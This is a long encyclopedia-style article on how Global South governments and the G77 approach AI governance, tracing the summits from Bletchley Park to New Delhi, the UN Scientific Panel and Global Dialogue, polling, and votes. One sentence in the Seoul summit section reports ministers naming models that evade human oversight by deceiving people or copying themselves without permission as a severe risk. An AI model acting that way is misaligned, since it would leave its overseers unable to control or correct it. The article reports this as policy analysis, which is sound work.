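# Development-first positions of the Global South on AI risk governance

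## What a development-first position on AI is, and where it is negotiated

The development-first position on artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that governments should judge rules for AI first by whether they help poorer countries gain access to the technology, the capacity to build and regulate it, and economic growth. Many governments of the Global South hold this view. The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, most of which negotiate at the United Nations (UN) through the Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc with well over a hundred members. In July 2026, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Uruguay's delegation read out the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which called AI "first and foremost, a development issue".

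The phrase sets an order of importance. Negotiators who accept it judge an agreement by the infrastructure, money, skills and technology it brings to developing countries. They consider safety principles incomplete until developing countries get help applying them, and Uruguay's delegation endorsed human oversight, transparency and accountability on that condition. They also expect a government that wants to restrict a transfer of AI to explain why the restriction will not hold poorer countries back. Negotiators can hold this position without thinking AI is harmless, though Uruguay's delegation did not mention the most severe risks.

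### The terms of the argument

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The frontier-risk agenda is policy aimed at the severe harms such models might cause: help with building weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control over the systems. This agenda also has support inside the UN. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, warned in its Preliminary Report that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa of the Philippines and Yoshua Bengio of Canada.

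Capacity-building is help that lets a country use, build and regulate AI for itself. It can mean skills, data, institutions, money, or compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). The AI divide, in the narrow sense, is the gap between those who have access to AI and those who do not. The Panel widened the term to include infrastructure, talent and the ability to govern. The difference matters in a negotiation because a donor can close the narrow gap with subscriptions without changing the wider one. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, made this point in Geneva, arguing in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that access without the capability to use it does not count as inclusion.

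Policy space is the UN's term for a state's freedom to choose its own development policies without outside constraint. For AI, the South Centre takes it to require interoperable rather than uniform national rules, so that they work together while each country tests its own approach. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, applied the idea to geopolitics, saying that countries have the right to choose AI products independently and "should not be coerced into taking sides" (Zhang, 2026, *China calls for inclusive AI development, rejects pressure to choose sides*).

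The label Global South covers very different countries. China negotiates alongside the G77 and is the world's second AI power, while *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that only about 13 of the African Union's 55 members had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Okolo and Raji prefer the term "Global Majority", which they define by a shared history of economic marginalisation and racialisation. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) uses Global Majority for people and Global South for states. Neither term is much help in predicting how a particular government will vote.

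### How concentrated AI is

The Panel gives figures for the AI divide in its wide sense. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15%, and all other countries together held 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91% of all these models, so companies, not governments, make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. Figures on expertise are older and rougher. Anthony and colleagues estimate that almost 60% of the world's "elite" AI researchers are in the United States. The Panel also cites a UN Conference on Trade and Development count of 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

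These numbers show concentration, but not a clean divide between North and South. The 10% covers Germany and Japan as well as Brazil and Kenya, and the Panel found that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up. The compute figure also measures where machines are located, not who can rent time on them. A country with no large cluster can still buy access, but only on the owner's terms and for as long as the owner agrees.

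### Priority, legitimacy, suspicion

Speakers who put development first often run together three claims that rest on quite different evidence.

The priority claim is that poorer countries have more urgent problems than severe risks from frontier AI. Anthony and colleagues argue that the main AI risks there come from long patterns of extraction, exclusion and marginalisation, much more than from the system failures that safety researchers in the North focus on. People who go further and dismiss catastrophic risk as a luxury for countries without such problems are making the rich-country-concern objection. In more than 1,500 written submissions to the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). This is at best suggestive of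 poorer countries' priorities, because the tally combines rich and poor governments and the respondents chose themselves.

A government can act on the priority claim without adopting the other two. Tanzania's government wanted AI to help it decide where to spend its road-maintenance budget. Existing algorithms failed because they had been trained on smooth American and European roads, so the government worked with researchers on a hand-labelled set of images of Tanzania's roads, which are largely unpaved. The project did not require a view on who should write the world's AI rules or on anyone's motives.

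The legitimacy claim is that rules do not bind countries that had no part in making them. For treaties this is ordinary international law, since a treaty binds only the states that join it. The claim is harder to apply to rules that reach a country anyway, through products, technical standards and trade. Okolo and Raji describe how the European Union's data-protection law became a model abroad, the so-called Brussels effect, and see the EU's AI Act having a similar impact. Most of the countries affected had no part in drafting either law. The South Centre concludes that talks on AI governance are legitimate only if the Global South has an equal voice in them.

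Countries can want a say in AI rules and also want more work on safety. At the Geneva Dialogue, Costa Rica suggested a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Chatham House takes this to mean comparable risk classes, incident reports that countries can exchange, and evaluation methods that work in many languages. Costa Rica was asking to help write safety rules, and its proposal does not suggest that such rules are a trick.

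The suspicion claim is about motive, and holds that safety is a cover for keeping an advantage. It usually takes the form of the gatekeeping charge, which is that safety rules serve, or are meant, to keep advanced technology with those who already have it. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post written shortly before the first AI summit in 2023, Adan predicted how this charge would gain support. If a few rich states draft the first frameworks and stress the danger of technology spreading, she argued, the countries left out will see a conflict with their own growth and stop trusting the process. Her precedents are the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which she thinks faltered because major economies had shut others out.

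Here too a government can hold the suspicion and still ask for strict rules. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, China's envoy, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony. China also called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation for the sake of safety. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) takes Fu to mean the United States, whose representative rejected global governance of AI at the same meeting. Fu was therefore objecting to the refusal of common rules, which is almost the reverse of the gatekeeping charge, though the alleged motive is the same. China also makes a version of the legitimacy claim, since its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes the UN as the main channel for AI governance, but it did not argue in the Security Council debate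 that safety could wait.

The three claims need separating because each calls for a different answer. Evidence about who suffers which harms, and how badly, bears on the priority claim. The legitimacy claim concerns who has seats and votes. If anything eases the suspicion, it is whether the states that ask for restraint apply it to their own companies and share what they can safely share. Settling one claim doesn't settle the others, since a club of rich countries can write a sound rule and a company can profit from a warning that is true.

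### What the public thinks

A government's position on AI may not match public opinion, and polls offer a partial check on the common belief that people in developing countries are mostly hopeful about AI. Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026. Malay Mail (2026) reports that 83% of respondents in China said AI products and services made them excited, compared with an average of 51% across all countries, 38% in Western Europe and 33% in the United States. Ipsos ran the survey online and warned that in some countries, Malaysia among them, its samples leaned towards city-dwellers and people with more schooling or money. These samples therefore overrepresent the people who stand to gain from AI soonest.

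Pew Research Center (2025) dealt with much of that problem by interviewing nationally representative samples, face to face in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Brazil, among others. Its results are less positive. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries a median of 34% of adults were mainly concerned about AI's growing use in daily life and 16% were mainly excited. Part of the difference comes from the question, since Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern and a person can easily feel both. Countries still differ in some cases. *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (Axios, 2025) reports that 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited, compared with half of Americans. South Korea, a rich country, was lower still at 16%, so income cannot be the whole explanation.

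Low concern may also reflect low familiarity. In IT-Online's account of the Pew data, 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 53% of Japanese. Other surveys conflict with the Ipsos results. Anthony and colleagues cite a 2021 poll for the Lloyd's Register Foundation in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a June 2026 poll by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. That share combines rich and emerging economies, so it cannot show that Nigerians worry as much as Germans. On balance, the polls support the idea that people in several developing countries expect a lot from AI, but they are poor evidence that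 those people are indifferent to its risks.

### Where governments negotiate

Talks on AI take place in three kinds of venue, which differ in who attends and in what they can decide.

- The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and reached New Delhi in February 2026. The host government draws up the guest list, so developing countries attend by invitation. Governments sign declarations there that carry no legal force. The first summit also commissioned a recurring scientific review, and 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (the club of mostly rich economies) each named an adviser to the latest edition, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
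- The UN General Assembly seats all 193 member states, with one vote each. It can set up bodies and pass resolutions, but its resolutions on AI recommend and do not bind. In 2025 it created the Scientific Panel, which assesses evidence and may not prescribe policy, and the Global Dialogue, whose mandate, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Representatives of 170 countries came to Geneva, according to Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, and the next session is in New York in 2027. A seat is of limited use to a delegation that cannot afford the flight, and in the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) to the preparatory talks in April the group asked for travel support.
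- Clubs set principles and common policies for their own members. No developing country belongs to the G7 group of large rich democracies. When Adan wrote, the OECD's 38 members included Mexico, Turkey, Colombia and Costa Rica, and the 29 members of the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller forum, included Brazil, India and Senegal. Developing countries have clubs as well. The leaders of BRICS, the grouping named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued their first joint statement on AI governance in July 2025, as reported by Sun (2025), in *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance*.

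Adan argues against relying on clubs, but she first sets out the case for them. Small groups agree faster, most of the risk comes from the few countries that host leading developers, and rules agreed among a few can spread, as when the OECD's plan for a global minimum tax eventually took in more than 130 countries. She replies with concerns from the frontier-risk agenda itself. AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper, and if one country fails to stop the publication of software useful for designing biological weapons, the damage could be global. If rules will need nearly every country's cooperation in ten years, governments that had no part in writing them will be harder to persuade.

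The G77 calls the UN the "most legitimate and inclusive forum", but Chatham House judges that the UN process begun in Geneva cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China, where almost all the leading models come from.

On 25 November 2026, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, voted on a Russian draft on civilian AI that called for wider access for developing countries and warned against monopoly by a few companies and states. It passed by 79 votes to 57 over American and European objections, with 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) and 42 according to Russian outlets. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, India, Egypt and China among the votes in favour. The 79 votes are well short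 of the G77's membership, so a good part of the group abstained, voted no or stayed away. Russia's authorship may be part of the reason. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

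## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi, 2023 to 2026

The final texts of the four AI summits are not binding, so they are mainly useful as a record of what a changing group of governments was willing to sign. Over the four summits, the focus moved from the dangers of frontier AI to the spread of useful AI, or, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it, from existential risk at Bletchley Park to real-world impact in New Delhi. New Delhi was the first of these summits held in the Global South, but the wording of the texts and the lists of signatories only partly support crediting developing countries with the change.

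The texts from all four summits are public. The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In Seoul, leaders issued a short declaration and ministers a longer statement. Both appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) posted the Paris statement with a list of signatories, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) did the same for New Delhi.

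| Summit | Risks in the text | What governments asked of developers | What they offered developing countries | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models, with possible catastrophic harm | Safety testing, evaluations, openness about plans to limit harmful capabilities | A welcome for policies that could help them build capacity | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
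| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Assess and reduce harms; work with governments on risk thresholds | Joint research, training, a place in discussions | 27 countries and the EU, without China or Brazil |
| Paris, February 2025 | Risks to "information integrity" | Nothing new | A platform for public-interest AI, with help on data, compute, talent and finance | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US or UK |
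| New Delhi, February 2026 | None; a reference to "potential security aspects" | Nothing specific | Voluntary frameworks and shared libraries of tools and examples | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, UK and China |

### Risks and developers' duties

The Bletchley Declaration covers present-day problems with AI as well as frontier risks, and does not contain the phrase "existential risk". The signatories began with AI already in use in housing, employment, health and justice, and listed bias, privacy and human oversight among the problems that needed urgent attention. They then turned to frontier models, where they saw risks from deliberate misuse and from systems that do not follow human intent, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

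Ministers in Seoul were more exact, describing two capabilities that could make a model a severe risk. One is meaningfully helping non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also set themselves the task of working with companies and researchers on the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and of developing proposals before the Paris summit.

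The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted companies' voluntary commitments, but they used the word "risks" only once, in a promise to keep working on threats to the integrity of information.

At the later summits, governments said less about risk and asked less of developers. At Bletchley they said the makers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. In Seoul ministers repeated the point and accepted duties of their own, such as setting frameworks for frontier models in their jurisdictions and promoting credible outside evaluations. They also planned to share testing methods through AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test models for dangerous capabilities and failures. The Paris and New Delhi texts have no comparable passage.

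India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed the statements at both Bletchley and Seoul, which contain the most explicit warnings about severe risk in the summit series. Their signatures are some evidence that rich governments are not alone in taking such risks seriously. The evidence is weak, though, because a non-binding statement commits a government to little, and a minister may sign mainly to keep an invitation to the next meeting.

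### Promises to developing countries, and who signed

At Bletchley, governments only "welcome" policies that could help developing countries with capacity-building. In Seoul, ministers committed to cooperation on research, training and AI education. Neither text gave sums or dates. On paper, Paris came closest of the four summits to a development-first position. Its signatories wrote of the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries build AI capacities, and a group of founding members launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support projects on data, model development, compute, talent and financing. The signatories also acknowledged the African Union's AI strategy among other initiatives, wanted to avoid market concentration, and reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel.

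Attendance widened over the same period. By a count of the published lists, three African countries signed at Bletchley, three in Seoul, seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi. In Seoul, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, all of them rich, also signed a leaders' declaration. China signed at Bletchley but is on neither Seoul list, though the Chinese company Zhipu.ai signed a separate set of company commitments there.

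Paris was the only summit with a conspicuous refusal to sign, by the United States and Britain. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that neither government immediately explained its decision. A British spokesperson later complained that the text had too little of practical use on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. That article counted 64 signatories, four more than the Canadian list, possibly because of late additions, since the French presidency had said that more countries could join.

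Late additions also explain the different figures for New Delhi. On 21 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had joined the declaration, a total of 88, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) put the total at 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The official list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

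That wide-ranging list includes the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel, Ukraine and Cuba. Nigeria and South Africa, which signed in Paris, are missing from the New Delhi list, as is the African Union Commission. Türkiye, which signed at Bletchley, is missing too. Their absence does not prove that they refused to sign, since a government may have stayed away or not finished its internal approval. Still, the total grew even though two of Africa's biggest economies were no longer on the list.

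### A close reading of the New Delhi Declaration

India organized the summit around seven pillars, which it called chakras, and the declaration has a section on each. The sections cover access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, security and trust, science, social empowerment, human capital, and energy-efficient systems.

The words "risk", "safety", "frontier", "catastrophic" and "harm" do not appear in the published New Delhi text. It comes closest to a warning in the section on secure and trusted AI, where the signatories note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley, the signatories called deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" from frontier models "especially urgent". The New Delhi phrase appears to be a weakened version of that sentence. The text does not define "security", which could mean protection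 against hackers, national security or something wider.

The same section contains the only reference to what companies might do about these issues. The signatories recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They do not identify the measures or ask any company to take one. The text does not commit anyone to self-regulation, since a government that wants to legislate can cite the words about policy frameworks. But no signatory could use it to press a frontier developer to do anything the developer did not already want to do.

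The rest consists largely of initiatives that the signatories acknowledge without joining. To "take note" of a document, in diplomatic drafting, is to register that it exists. Governments in New Delhi took note of:

- the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for wider access to basic AI resources;
- the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI uses for other countries to copy;
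- a network of institutions that use AI in science;
- a platform for sharing what works in social empowerment;
- principles and a playbook on retraining workers;
- a playbook on resilient infrastructure.

The signatories of the New Delhi declaration used the slightly warmer verb "recognize" for the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices, and for a set of principles on efficient AI. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, which is a few pages long.

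The declaration is also weak by the standards of the development-first position. It does not mention money or use the terms "developing countries", "Global South", "divide" or "capacity-building". It also omits the United Nations, human rights and market concentration, which all featured in Paris. It expresses only a general wish for "all countries" to have affordable access to AI resources, with respect for national sovereignty and national laws. The reference to sovereignty and national laws is a gain for policy space, though it requires no concession from the leading AI powers.

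Governments had settled the substance of the New Delhi Declaration at least nine days before the summit's plenary. The revised draft that circulated in the EU Council on 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final text only in small points of spelling and grammar. Neither version contains the words "risk", "safety", "frontier", "catastrophic" or "harm". Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that the declaration was due on a Friday but came out late on Saturday, with both the US and China among its endorsers. The delay was more likely about signatures than about cutting language on risk to win over the United States.

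### What the companies promised

Companies have made separate promises around the summits, and these show the change of subject most clearly. Before Bletchley, the British government encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, as it told Parliament. In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them, as well as G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East and three companies from Asia. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

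According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised in Seoul to publish a framework setting out how it measures the risks of its frontier models, the thresholds above which it would judge those risks intolerable, and the steps it would take to stay below them. If its safeguards could not keep a model below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The companies were also to publish details of the thresholds before the summit in France. The obvious weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, but the companies did commit to restraint under stated conditions and to a deadline.

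The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Vaishnaw announced on 19 February, have a different purpose. Nolan describes two of them. Companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South. The consultancy The Asia Group lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

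The New Delhi commitments have the word "frontier" in their title, but TIME found no overt mention in them of earlier summits' efforts to coordinate on AI risk. Several companies that signed both the Seoul and New Delhi commitments had promised in Seoul to hold back a model if they could not make it safe enough, while in New Delhi they promised statistics and language tests. The new commitments did not cancel the old ones, but nobody used the New Delhi summit to review progress on them.

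The language commitment has some value for safety. A model that behaves well in English can fail in a language its developers hardly tested, and most of the people affected live outside rich countries. Usage data could be just as helpful to a labour ministry that can't otherwise see how AI is changing local work. Both commitments are voluntary, so their value depends on what the companies choose to release.

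### Defenders and critics of the turn to "impact"

In Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), Vaishnaw defended the commitments as a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance" that balances innovation with equity. He also spoke of the need for "collective solutions for mitigating risks", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. His ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, argued that Bletchley was a closed meeting, while India let in 300,000 people, many of them young engineers who would otherwise never hear leading researchers speak.

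Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives a sympathetic account of why the change was popular. Much of the world wants a share in AI and fears being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that do not fit local needs. Brookings also thinks safety survived in New Delhi as a matter of testing and standards. Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report there, and several groups, including safety networks that bring in developing countries, held sessions on evaluating models. On this view, safety work happened outside the declaration.

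The defenders' case is also helped by the fact that most governments at these summits have no frontier developer to regulate, so a text made up of duties for such developers gives their ministers little to do at home. Health and education ministries everywhere have to decide whether to buy AI systems, and exchanging working examples is useful to them now. The UN's Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report can keep assessing severe risks without a summit declaration.

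Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on severe AI risk, told Nolan that child safety, national security and loss of control came up in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but did not reach the official outcome. The Seoul commitments give his complaint more force, because they were made at one summit with the next as their deadline. Summits can bring heads of government and company chiefs into one room to make promises about a danger, which scientific reports do not do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for controls on advanced AI, was milder. He took the existence of any commitments as a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

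Other critics came closer to the development-first position. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, said the photo opportunities made the summit look as if it was about "Silicon Valley's Impact in India", but away from the cameras he saw real appetite for open-source and locally adapted AI. Nolan observed that the declaration sidesteps how few economies and companies hold the computing power, data and expertise to build frontier models. People who had hoped for a coalition of middle powers left disappointed, and some policymakers thought the event felt like a trade fair. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, warned in his keynote that every hospital and government running AI needs access to its on-off switch, since an outside supplier could withdraw the service. The declaration does not address how a country can keep its access to AI once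 it has it.

A text could satisfy one of these two sets of critics and not the other, because a strong commitment on testing frontier models would not help a country without compute, and cheaper compute would not make the models safer. The New Delhi summit delivered neither, so its breadth came at the expense of both groups. Its defenders would have a much stronger case if the signatories had given up the language on severe risk in return for money or guaranteed access.

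### Who moved the agenda

The focus of the AI summits began to widen beyond safety before India hosted one. In Seoul, under British and South Korean chairs, ministers placed innovation and inclusivity beside safety as linked priorities. The French hosts called the Paris summit an "action" summit, and US Vice President J.D. Vance used his speech there to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity", as Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, later put it. However, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) notes that India co-organised the Paris summit, so the shift there was not purely French or American.

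The United States rejected the Paris text but signed the New Delhi text a year later, so comparing the two is the best test of whether the Global South drove the change. If it had, we would expect the second text to be stronger on finance, capacity-building and the role of the UN, which the G77 regularly demands. It is weaker on all three. The content that was dropped matches quite closely the objections Kratsios (2026) raised in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He told the delegates that "we totally reject global governance of AI", complained that the UN's Global Dialogue keeps up "a general atmosphere of fear", and described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions".

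The match does not prove that Washington edited the text, since a host that wanted Iran, Israel, Russia and the EU on one list would have had reason to drop contested words anyway. Brookings offers another reading of the American signature, that the administration may be open to voluntary cooperation as long as nothing binds it. These explanations are compatible, and neither the draft nor the final text shows who asked for which omission. Kratsios called the move from safety to action to impact "clearly a positive development" but suspected that it was largely cosmetic.

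Kratsios also said that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". This is close to the other side's gatekeeping charge, but it came from the government of the country with the most powerful AI companies. His remedy was for developing countries to buy US technology. He offered loans and other finance from several US agencies for countries importing US chips, cloud services and models, a scheme to fit local companies into those exports, and technical volunteers through the Peace Corps. He presented the package as a route to sovereignty and promised systems that the buyer would own. Developing countries may well gain from these offers, but they would also become more dependent on suppliers under US law.

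Commercial interests also favored a focus on deployment. Torres, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, said openly that this emphasis benefits US firms, which dominate the market for applied AI. Indian business also benefited. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology over two years. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035, while Microsoft said it was on course to spend $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains intended to counter China. These interests gave India little reason to devote the summit to warnings, though they don't show that companies drafted the declaration.

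The Global South was only partly responsible for the shift in the summits' agenda. India chose the theme of impact, widened participation and brought in many new signatories, and the demand for access that it voiced is real. But the agenda began to shift earlier, at summits hosted by rich countries. By the end, the parts of the development agenda that survived were those that the United States and the large companies could also accept, namely access to AI products and respect for national laws. Public finance, a central role for the UN and action against market concentration did not survive.

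### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. Swiss President Guy Parmelin made the announcement in New Delhi in front of the leaders of India and Brazil, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo centre in Geneva, back to back with AI for Good, the annual event of the UN's telecommunications agency. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity "for all", and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority brings back the word "safe", but applies it to the use of AI rather than its development.

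Swiss officials also want "stable and effective processes" for global discussions on AI governance, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). Such processes would be new to the summits, where each host has largely reset the subject, and could be hard to reconcile with the American rejection of global governance. The 2027 summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss delegate in charge is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN physics laboratory until 2025. The summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors may not exert undue influence on it, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. In September 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister who had presented the plans, was still promising success on a budget that Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit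 für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) called rather small.

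## The Group of 77 and the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The G77 wants public finance and a central role for the UN, both of which governments left out of the New Delhi Declaration. It has a better chance of getting them in the UN General Assembly, where developing countries hold most of the votes. Between 2024 and 2026, those countries won a new UN scientific panel on AI and a recurring UN dialogue in the Assembly, but no fund. The G77's statements from this period are the best record of how the bloc as a whole treats safety. It accepts safety as a principle and wants help applying it, but it has hardly addressed the risks of frontier AI.

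### Two resolutions and a compact, 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus on 21 March 2024, as China News Service reported. The United States led the drafting, and the title linked "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to sustainable development. Developing countries thus got the United States, the leading AI power, to agree that safe AI should serve development, though only in a recommendation.

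In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, led by China, on AI capacity-building. The United States supported it, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*, and Vedomosti reports that 140 countries backed it. Neither resolution entitled developing countries to funding or technology. Both covered only civilian uses of AI, although China's UN envoy, Fu Cong, said military uses also needed attention.

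Developing countries won more in September 2024, when member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital policy. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said the Compact gave the UN its first independent scientific panel on AI and its first dialogue on AI in which every government has a seat. His remarks appear in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

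Member states also asked the Secretary-General to find ways of paying for AI capacity-building. The request appears in the UN's *Objective 5.9*, and its wording protected donors. He was to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" in consultation with "potential contributors", taking into account an advisory body's earlier proposal for a Global Fund on AI. Developing countries got the fund mentioned in an agreed text, but in return they accepted that nobody had promised to create it.

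### Resolution 79/325 and the vote on the Scientific Panel

Governments needed almost another year to agree on how the two bodies would work. The Assembly adopted the terms by consensus in resolution 79/325, which Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel* dates to 26 August 2025. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the Panel's scientific independence and the "multi-stakeholder" Dialogue, in which companies, academics and civil-society groups take part alongside governments. Iraq, speaking for the G77, stressed capacity-building and participation. The UN's account of the meeting quotes the Iraqi delegate as saying that the group had shown "considerable flexibility", but the group did not compromise on its core priorities.

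Some of that flexibility probably concerned control of the Dialogue and the Panel. The G77 wanted governments at the centre, and in January 2026 it was still asking for a Dialogue with "a strong intergovernmental foundation". The Dialogue already involved "Governments and all relevant stakeholders" in a negotiating draft that the UN (2025) circulated in June. Under that draft, the Secretary-General would run an open call for Panel experts and recommend a closed list of forty names to the Assembly. He would have to consider states' nominees but would not have to accept them.

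Under this arrangement, developing countries could not send their own representatives to the Panel, but they gained geographic balance as a criterion for choosing members, and the final decision went to a body in which they have a majority. The exchange probably served them well, because findings about the concentration of computing power are harder to dismiss when they come from experts whom governments did not pick.

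In February 2026 the Secretary-General presented a list of forty experts for the Panel, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States insisted on a recorded vote, and the Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN's record. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide strategic competition. The Panel may only assess evidence, so this description of it was wrong. The statement makes more sense as a warning that the United States would resist any rules that followed.

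Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the G77, so the bloc was not unanimous, and 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. The EU, Canada, Australia, South Korea and Israel were among those that welcomed the Panel in a joint statement. Ukraine also joined the statement, and explained that it had abstained because it objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

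Uruguay, speaking for the G77, regretted that anyone had called a vote. China asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" of its work, and Iran said that the "voice of developing countries must be heard". Britain instead asked the Panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and settling disagreements.

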